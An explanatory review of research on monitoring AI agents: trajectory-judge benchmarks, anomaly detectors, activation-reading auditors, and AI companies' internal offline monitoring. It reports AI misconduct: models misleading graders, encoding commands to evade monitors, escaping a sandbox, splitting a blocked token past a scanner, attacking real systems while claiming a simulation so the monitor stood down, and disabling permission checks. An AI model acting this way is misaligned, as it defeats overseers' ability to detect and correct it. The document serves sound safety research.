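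These results don't show whether models let bad runs pass, and a benchmark with only failed runs can't measure false alarms. Rahman and colleagues included correct runs in their benchmark, TRAVERSE. It draws on existing collections such as TRAIL, a set of 148 agent logs with labelled errors. In each failed run, annotators marked the first decision that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led it away from a solution. Six frontier models then judged whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, where. The table shows results for three of them on software repairs and command-line tasks. The false-alarm rates are calculated here from the published precision, recall and numbers of runs.

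| Runs | Judge | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 27% |
| Software | GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| Terminal | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 51% | 25% |
| Terminal | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 70% | 30% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 32% |

On the software runs, Opus 4.6 behaves as if runs are correct by default, while GPT-5.5 flags more than half of the correct ones. On the terminal runs, Opus 4.6 flags half of the correct ones too. So the tendency that Liu and colleagues describe appears in some models on some material, but it isn't a general trait of frontier models.

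A lower threshold wouldn't make Opus 4.6 a good monitor of software runs either, because its sensitivity (*d′*) there is only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for GPT-5.5. On the terminal runs, Opus 4.6 scores 1.4 and GPT-5.5 scores 1.2. The software failures may be harder to detect because little in them looks wrong. Across both kinds of task, 84% of the failed runs ended with a step that looked correct on its own.

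Requiring the exact step is a somewhat strict test, since people also disagree about where a run first went wrong (Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.73). If an answer within three steps of the label counts as right, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the software runs rises from 22% to 49%. An answer that close would often be enough for a human reviewer, who could read the few steps around it.

### Training a model to find mistakes

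Rahman and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs. Most steps in a run are correct, so a badly designed reward would teach a model to approve everything. To prevent this, they scored its judgements of failed runs as follows:

step score = share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps flagged

The step score multiplies the two shares, so a model that accepts every step gets 1 × 0 = 0. If the shares were averaged, the same model would get 0.5 without finding any mistakes. The step score made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on a correct verdict on the whole run.

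Scout located mistakes better than the frontier models, including in scientific work, which it was not trained on. When it chose among several agent attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 90.2% of its choices were successful, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

TrajAD's skill also carried over to new material, but less completely. When Liu and colleagues left the embodied tasks out of training, the model found the right step and error in 38% of those tasks, compared with 11% without training and 53% with training on all the domains.

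Models trained on altered runs may learn to recognise the alteration instead of the mistake. In TrajBench, a language model rewrote everything after the altered step, while the normal runs stayed as they were, so a model might detect anomalies by the change in style. The test on embodied tasks can't rule this out, because its anomalies were made the same way. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data. They had planted faults by changing which earlier step a later one depended on, which broke a pattern that held in every clean run. A trivial check for the broken pattern found all the faults, so they stopped treating results on that data as evidence of skill. Scout's training avoids the problem because the agents made the mistakes themselves.

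### Learning the shape of normal runs

Advani's Trajectory Guard learned mainly from normal runs. It turns the user's task and each of the agent's steps into lists of numbers. A small network then reads the steps in order and condenses them into a single list of 128 numbers, which the system uses to check whether the run suits the task and whether the steps form a normal sequence.

For the first check, training moves each run close to its own task and away from other tasks. For the second, another network tries to rebuild the original steps from the 128 numbers. It learns to do this for normal runs, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the sequence is unusual. Training minimises the sum of both errors:

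total error = mismatch between task and run + 0.5 × reconstruction error

Both parts matter. In a validation test, F1 was 0.82 with the first alone, 0.75 with the second alone and 0.92 with both.

Advani trained the system on 5,752 normal runs and used some altered ones to set the threshold. On new altered runs from two collections, its F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.94. Across both, the system caught 91% of the anomalies and flagged roughly 5% of the normal runs. It took 32 milliseconds per run, compared with 557 to 892 for the language-model judges. At that speed, a company could check every run and send only the suspicious ones to a slower monitor.

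Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% of the runs in an outside security benchmark and 92% of those in Who&When. These two results are weak evidence because neither set contained normal runs.

Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps of a run reached an F1 of at most 0.69. One odd step hardly changes the average, just as one improbable word hardly changes the perplexity of a long log. Trajectory Guard only reduces this problem, since it also compresses the whole run into 128 numbers. Its F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten, and the software and terminal runs in TRAVERSE average about 30 steps.

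Like the video detectors trained on normal scenes, such a system depends on what it has learned to treat as normal. *OAT*, a method introduced in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), learns how successful runs develop and looks for the point where a failed run departs from them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) objects that OAT learns only what success looks like, because it never trains on failures. It could then flag a step that is unusual but harmless. It might also miss the step that caused the failure if successful agents take similar steps, such as clearing a directory to free up space.

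### Steps that are missing

The anomalies in TrajBench and the ones Advani inserted are mostly wrong or unnecessary steps. But an agent can also do harm by skipping a step, such as backing up a database before changing it. In the altered photographs, models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones, and they have a similar weakness with text.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the task was to find inserted lines instead, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. The scores are out of date because the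 models are from 2025 or earlier, but the models were much worse at finding omissions than insertions, even though a simple program can find both perfectly.

Expectations from training can't be the main cause, because the models were given the complete text. Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, since a deleted line leaves no token to attend to. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where lines were missing.

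If the explanation is right, the blank approval field from the earlier example is a relatively easy case, because the empty field marks what is missing. A log with no approval entry at all should be harder. Developers could therefore help monitors by having the software write a line for every required step, even if only to record that the step didn't happen.

A monitor usually has no complete copy to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied that harder situation with medical notes. A judge read the transcript of a consultation and a note summarising it. Some notes were missing one fact, and others had one added or altered. Counting ties as half, the eight versions of the judge scored the flawed note below a clean copy 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing,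 where guessing gives 50%. Telling the judge to look for missing information helped only a little. These judges answered without reasoning first, which may have made the task harder.

Checking the note against a list of facts helped more. In one method, a model lists the important facts from the transcript before it sees the note, then checks whether the note includes each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure and let the model reason caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. The best of the eight original versions had caught only 8.3% and flagged 6.5%. Both methods still missed most omissions, and they did worst when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

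These results lend some support to the earlier idea of having a monitor list what a run should contain before it checks the log. A list also guards against a monitor that reports gaps everywhere. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers, some with entries missing. In one test, a frontier model detected missing entries in 64% of the incomplete lists, but it also proposed adding entries to 54% of the complete ones. In another test, it proposed additions to complete lists more often (84%) than it detected real gaps (57%).

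### Descriptions that accompany code

A monitor usually sees an agent's actions alongside the agent's notes, the results of earlier checks and the monitor's own instructions, and these can change its verdict even if the actions stay the same. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in code review by asking eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether pieces of code had a security flaw. They varied only the text around the code, changing what it conveyed about the author, how it worded the task, or what result it gave for an earlier check.

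Reassuring text usually made models report fewer flaws and alarming text usually made them report more, although a few models reacted the other way to information about the author or an earlier check. The wording of the task had the largest average effect, and it moved all eight models in the expected direction. Models' reports changed more for flaws that require reasoning about what the code does than for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

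The surrounding text changed the models' threshold for flagging code but left their ability to tell flawed code from sound code about the same. When they flagged more of the flawed code, they also flagged more of the sound code, by nearly the same amount. In the tests that varied the author, precision stayed between 49% and 55% where half the samples had a flaw, so a flag was little better than a guess. Models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the flaw.

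If a developer rewords a monitor's instructions and it then catches more bad runs, the new wording may have only lowered its threshold for flagging a run. To find out, the developer would have to run both versions on harmless logs as well and compare the false alarms.

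## Auditors that describe a model's internal states

An auditor that reads only text can miss what the text leaves out, so some auditors also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. People can't read these lists, so researchers use a second model to describe them in words. Below, "target" means the model under study and "describer" means the second model.

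Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give an example with a target trained to play a guessing game. The target hints at a secret word, such as "tree", but never uses it. To find the word, an auditor takes these steps:

1. Give the target a prompt that doesn't contain the word, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Write a question about the secret word for the describer, with placeholder tokens in front of it.
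3. Add the recorded activations to the describer's own activations at the placeholders.
4. Read the describer's answer.

The describer, called an activation oracle, is a copy of the target's original model, trained further to answer questions about activations. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a describer to write a few short passages about one activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

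variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and pushed the model's activations in the corresponding direction, the new rhyme appeared about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected what the model wrote.

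Auditors want these methods because a model's text can leave out what they most need to know. In one audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code claiming it had used none. Descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading a grader, which its output never mentioned. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for something similar in the small model Qwen3-8B. They gave it clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the runs in which it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions from runs without invention suggested that anything was invented.

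### The same score without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether descriptions from two older methods reveal anything that an auditor couldn't get from the target's input. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a describer that was not trained for the task. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describer and gives it the activations of the whole input. In the main tests, the target and the describer started as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model.

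Earlier studies had tested such methods on simple facts. For example, the target read a text about the United States, and the describer had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues added a comparison in which the same model got the text and the question but no activations.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
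| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The activations gave no overall advantage. They may have indicated only that the text was about the United States, and the describer may have supplied "dollar" from memory. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model given only the reconstructed text also averaged 64%. So a describer could get its score by recovering the text and answering from memory, although this doesn't prove that it did.

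### When the two models know different things

To test whether the descriptions reflect the target's knowledge or the describer's, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people, with details such as country of origin and favourite food. The describer had never seen the biographies. When the details fitted stereotypes about each person's name, LIT got 33% of them right on average. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT got less than 4% right, and the describer's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.

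Like the photograph of a five-legged dog, the shuffled biographies have a true answer that differs from the expected one. The describer tended to give the expected answer.

In a third version, the details themselves were invented, so an auditor could not guess them from stereotypes. Li and colleagues varied which model had learned them. The table shows results averaged over six kinds of detail.

| Model that had learned the invented details | Patchscopes | LIT |
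|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 35% | 24% |
| Describer only | 37% | 27% |

A faithful describer would score zero in the last row, because the target had no information about the details. Instead, the describers did about as well as when the target had that information. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of detail had at most ten possible values in the last two rows. But the target had never been exposed to those values, so even the guesses must have come from the describer's own training.

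The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The target had learned the details, but they may have been missing from the activations the describer received, or the describer may have been unable to put them into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also makes this distinction, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A description that mentions nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that nothing suspicious is there.

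Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled test in response to an earlier version of this study. Their oracles got about 14% of the details right for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained describers of the open models got about 5%. Better training therefore seems to let describers convey some information that only the target contains. Most answers were still wrong, though, and the researchers acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when they have little information.

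Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may learn as much by having that model read the text.

### A test that separates the two sources

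If the describer and the target have learned the same facts, an ordinary benchmark can't show whether a correct answer came from the target's internal states or from the describer's own knowledge. Likewise, it can't expose a judge that grades from memory when that memory matches the answer key. The problem is harder to spot during an audit, because there is no answer key for a model's internal states.

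The remedy is to test cases where the expected description and the true one differ. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the describer and the target respond differently, then checking whether the describer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. Another option is to use two copies of a model as targets, one taught that an invented person likes pizza and the other that she likes dumplings. Both would then read the same sentence about her. If the describer answered "pizza" for both, it would not be detecting the difference in what they had learned.

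In a test of this kind, Bazzani and Mossing left the text unchanged but added the direction for an unrelated concept to Qwen3-8B's activations. Nothing in the text suggested the concept, so if the describer mentioned it, that was good evidence that it had used the activations. Such mentions became more common over most of training, which shows that describers don't rely on the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing then trained the describer a little longer, with an extra reward for claims that matched the text or its likely continuation. This reduced false claims but also made the describer less likely to mention the added concept. The reward may have taught the describer to report only what the text supports, which is a mistake when the activations contain something else.

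### Invented details

Descriptions often contain details that the target never read. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four describers that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text contained a real name, but gave it as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

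These percentages overstate how often the descriptions were wrong about the target, because a claim can be missing from the text but true of the model's internal state, as with the planned rabbit. The descriptions were also informative enough for a judge that saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims. They found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes. This helps readers discount random inventions, but a describer with a strong expectation could repeat the same mistake at every token.

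*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a technique that samples several answers from an activation oracle and keeps those that agree. The same limit applies here, because the vision-language models that miscounted legs also gave consistent answers.

An auditor may need the details that are least reliable. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this by using one autoencoder's reconstructor in place of a human reader. The reconstructor ranked the description of the right activation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. That is not clearly better than guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test also treated the original descriptions as true,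 although they may have contained invented claims.

This weakness follows from the training, which rewards a description for helping to rebuild one activation but does not require it to rule out a similar but false account. A wrong name may still help the reconstructor if it is the right kind of name. When Lek and colleagues trained three describers with Anthropic's method, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or the measure.

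Lek and colleagues limited the increase by changing the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor had to use the description to remove noise from an activation. Bazzani and Mossing found that rewarding accurate claims throughout training made descriptions vague, so they used that reward only at the end. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs the source text from the activations and has a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text. A reader can inspect that text, but an auditor usually has the source text already.

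### Did the model suspect a test?

An important use of these methods is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions from 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% of responses counted as aware.

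A describer that starts as a copy of Opus 4.6 might recognise a test scenario itself, even if the target hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a describer could infer more than the activation contains, but argue that this is less likely when it is given only one activation and no leading question. They also found that measured awareness of testing fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. But the rewording changes the text as well as the target's beliefs, so a describer that recognised tests from the text would produce the same drop.

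Their other experiment is more informative. They pushed the target's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. But the target wrote new responses under this influence, so the text could have changed too. A cleaner test would run the describer on identical text with and without the push, as Bazzani and Mossing did with other concepts.

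### Models with a known hidden trait

Researchers can also test an auditor on a model with a trait they planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on text about a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent with an autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done.

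The describer in this test began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. An auditor who only wants to know what the training taught can still use the result, but it is weaker evidence that the target was thinking about the study when, for example, it added chocolate to a recipe. A describer made from a copy that had never read about the study would test this better.

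The auditing agent's expectations also hindered it. It seemed to assume that bad behaviour came from the later stages of training, and it mostly searched data from those stages. It did better when it had only the earlier data, which contained the fictional study.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An agent could question each model and then make ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With no special tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, activation oracles raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 14 of 16.

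Agents sometimes reached the wrong answer despite good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy, a more familiar fault. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

Planted traits may also be unusually easy to find, because they can put a concept into the activations that is unrelated to the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such changes would affect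 a model's behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, autoencoders or a third tool that reads activations than with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change affected the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four cases in which Anthropic's autoencoders had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the autoencoder's suggested cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In one case, Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in Russian and other languages, and the autoencoder's descriptions had pointed to faulty training data. Anthropic confirmed this explanation by finding training examples in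 which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

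## The monitors AI companies run on their own agents

In most of the tests so far, researchers knew which pictures or logs had something wrong with them. AI companies also monitor the agents that do the companies' own programming and research, but nobody knows how many of those agents' transcripts contain misconduct. GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, describes the usual arrangement in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026). People examine whatever a monitor has flagged in the transcripts, judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal harm but can't prevent the first harmful action.

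The companies mainly worry about misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. A misaligned agent could, for example, sabotage research into the risks it poses. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about their offline monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, assessed agents used inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

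### How much the monitors read

OpenAI has said it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Its monitor at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and the system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI reported finding no sabotage, but it did find agents that had encoded their commands to get around monitors or tried to upload files to the public internet.

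Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week study inside OpenAI that looked partly at monitoring coverage. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports their estimate that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.9% figure, since coding is only part of what agents do. The estimate applies to the system as it was on and before July 21, 2026, when OpenAI was already expanding it.

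Anthropic's coverage varies much more with the type of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document of that name, lists the rates:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, in common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6, reads output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, reads output only | 5% |
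| High-impact tool calls in common coding-agent software | Claude Opus 4.8, reads input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, reads input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, reads input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that reads only the output can't compare an action with the user's request unless the agent restates that request. About half of the text that passes through common agent software at some point reaches the monitor that reads more than the output.

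According to the same summary, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, even a good monitor will probably miss an attack. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 150 actions between finding a real company's website and losing access to it, and in a later test Anthropic's monitor flagged about half of the actions in that attack. If the company had sampled each action independently at 0.2%, the chance of reading and flagging at least one would have been:

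1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.5)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

At a sampling rate of 25%, detection would have been practically certain. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

After the monitors flag something, a second stage filters out likely false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to Anthropic's researchers. There appears to be no public figure for how many of those 50 are real misconduct, or for the share of OpenAI's flags that are correct.

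### How the known incidents came to light

Anthropic's best-documented incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, and the models attacked real systems. Anthropic began searching its transcripts for such cases on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The search found three incidents, the earliest from April. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

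That first search relied on AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic reported in September that it had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents again and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also already knew what those incidents looked like.

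In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitor covered the employee's agents.

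These are mostly gaps in monitoring coverage. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, for which it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If no monitor read a transcript, a problem missed in it can't be evidence of what a monitor expected to find.

People can also wrongly dismiss a problem that a monitor has caught. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those checks examined training tasks, not agents' transcripts, but offline monitoring also relies on people to judge whether a flag is real.

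### When the agent's reasoning persuades the monitor

Anthropic ran its monitors on three of the four incidents to find out what they would have done if they had read the transcripts. The offline monitor was Claude Opus 4.8 with the second-stage filter. Anthropic also tested auto mode, a check that can block an agent's proposed actions before they run.

| Model that carried out the attack | Offline monitor | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
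|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have flagged the incident | 7% |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most software for the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic concludes that these statements led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

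So the monitor could recognise the actions as suspicious, but the agent's explanation of them changed the monitor's verdict, much as reassuring text about a piece of code led models to report fewer flaws. But removing the agent's reasoning may also have made the monitor more likely to flag any hacking, including what the exercise called for. Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitor flags legitimate exercises when the reasoning is removed, which would show whether it became better at distinguishing real attacks from practice ones.

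Hiding the reasoning from every monitor, however, could cause them to miss incidents. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm it caused and written about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the user's messages, tool calls or tool results. Developers could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

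Neither the Mythos 5 result nor any other published account of company monitoring shows that a monitor missed something because of what it expected. In the Mythos 5 case, the agent claimed that the environment was simulated. The monitor may have believed this because such exercises usually are simulated, or it may have trusted whatever it read. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could keep the agent's reasoning the same and vary a note in the monitor's instructions. One version would say that exercises never reach the internet, and the other would say that several recently have. If the monitor flagged the attack only under the second note, its prior expectation would be part of the cause.

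Auto mode's low figure for the internal model is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic suggests that the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had instructions not to block intended exercise activity. Either the resemblance or the instructions could explain most of the result.

Claude's stated beliefs persuaded people too. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result without the earlier context, they were much more likely than the original agent to take it as a sign of a real system. A monitor might likewise do better if it recorded what each result indicated before reading the agent's interpretation.

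### Measuring recall when nobody knows the total

To calculate recall, a company has to know how many bad runs there were, including those its monitor missed. Reviewers can check every flag and still not know how many of the transcripts the monitor passed were bad.

People could read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor doesn't flag. If one transcript in 10,000 contained misconduct and the monitor missed half of these cases, they would have to read about 20,000 unflagged transcripts, on average, to find one missed case. At 50 a week, the number Anthropic's researchers review now, this would take nearly eight years. The reviewers would also have to recognise the misconduct.

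OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain misconduct, obvious in 200 and subtle in 800, and the monitor flags all the obvious cases and a tenth of the subtle ones, 280 in total. If employees report 20 cases, all obvious, the monitor will have flagged every one of them, even though its recall across all 1,000 is 28%.

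Both companies therefore also use synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Each company knows how many it made, so it can count how many the monitor misses. But even when the monitor flags most of the attacks it reads, most attacks can go undiscovered. In an invented example, agents carry out 100 attacks, and the monitor reads 80 of the transcripts and flags 72. The second-stage filter passes on 54, and reviewers recognise 45 as serious. The monitor flagged 90% of the attacks it read, but reviewers recognised only 45% of those that occurred. GovAI notes that Anthropic has reported how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the attacks get through the later filters to a person.

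GovAI recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

The first item calls for figures like Anthropic's sampling rates. GovAI also recommends that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, because otherwise the figures on human review and escalation aren't informative.

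That is difficult, because people can stage only what they can imagine. If the same team writes the monitor's instructions and the test attacks, both will omit any type of misconduct that nobody on the team thought of. The monitor can then score well on the test and still miss that misconduct in practice, as a model with a narrow list of offences may. High recall on staged anomalies in action logs has the same limitation.

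No published result shows that a company's monitor has failed in this way, but tests of the agents have failed this way. OpenAI paused its long-running model after it misbehaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) and then posted them publicly on GitHub. In another run, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

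Companies can replay real incidents instead of relying only on ones they imagine. OpenAI did this with a small set of cases in which its model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no rates. In one miss, the agent issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on the machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, so the low severity rating may reflect the outcome more than the danger of the action.

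Replaying known incidents is better than staging attacks for testing whether a monitor can handle something its designers didn't foresee. But replays leave out incidents nobody has discovered, which are the ones a company most needs to count.

### Anthropic's risk claim and METR's review

A company that can't measure its monitor's recall can still argue on other grounds that the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to pursue a harmful plan without revealing it in their reasoning. It also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If misalignment appears only in particular situations, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The company raised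 its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" as a precaution, though it thinks its arguments probably still support the lower rating.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi summarises part of the case for the safeguards, which is that a model would have to think about its plan so much to succeed even once that a monitor would catch it at some point. Repetition can make up for low recall. A monitor that caught only 5% of attempts would catch at least one of 100 attempts 99% of the time if its misses were independent. But the misses may share a cause. For example, an agent that always describes its environment as simulated could mislead the same monitor every time, so further attempts would add little chance of catching it.

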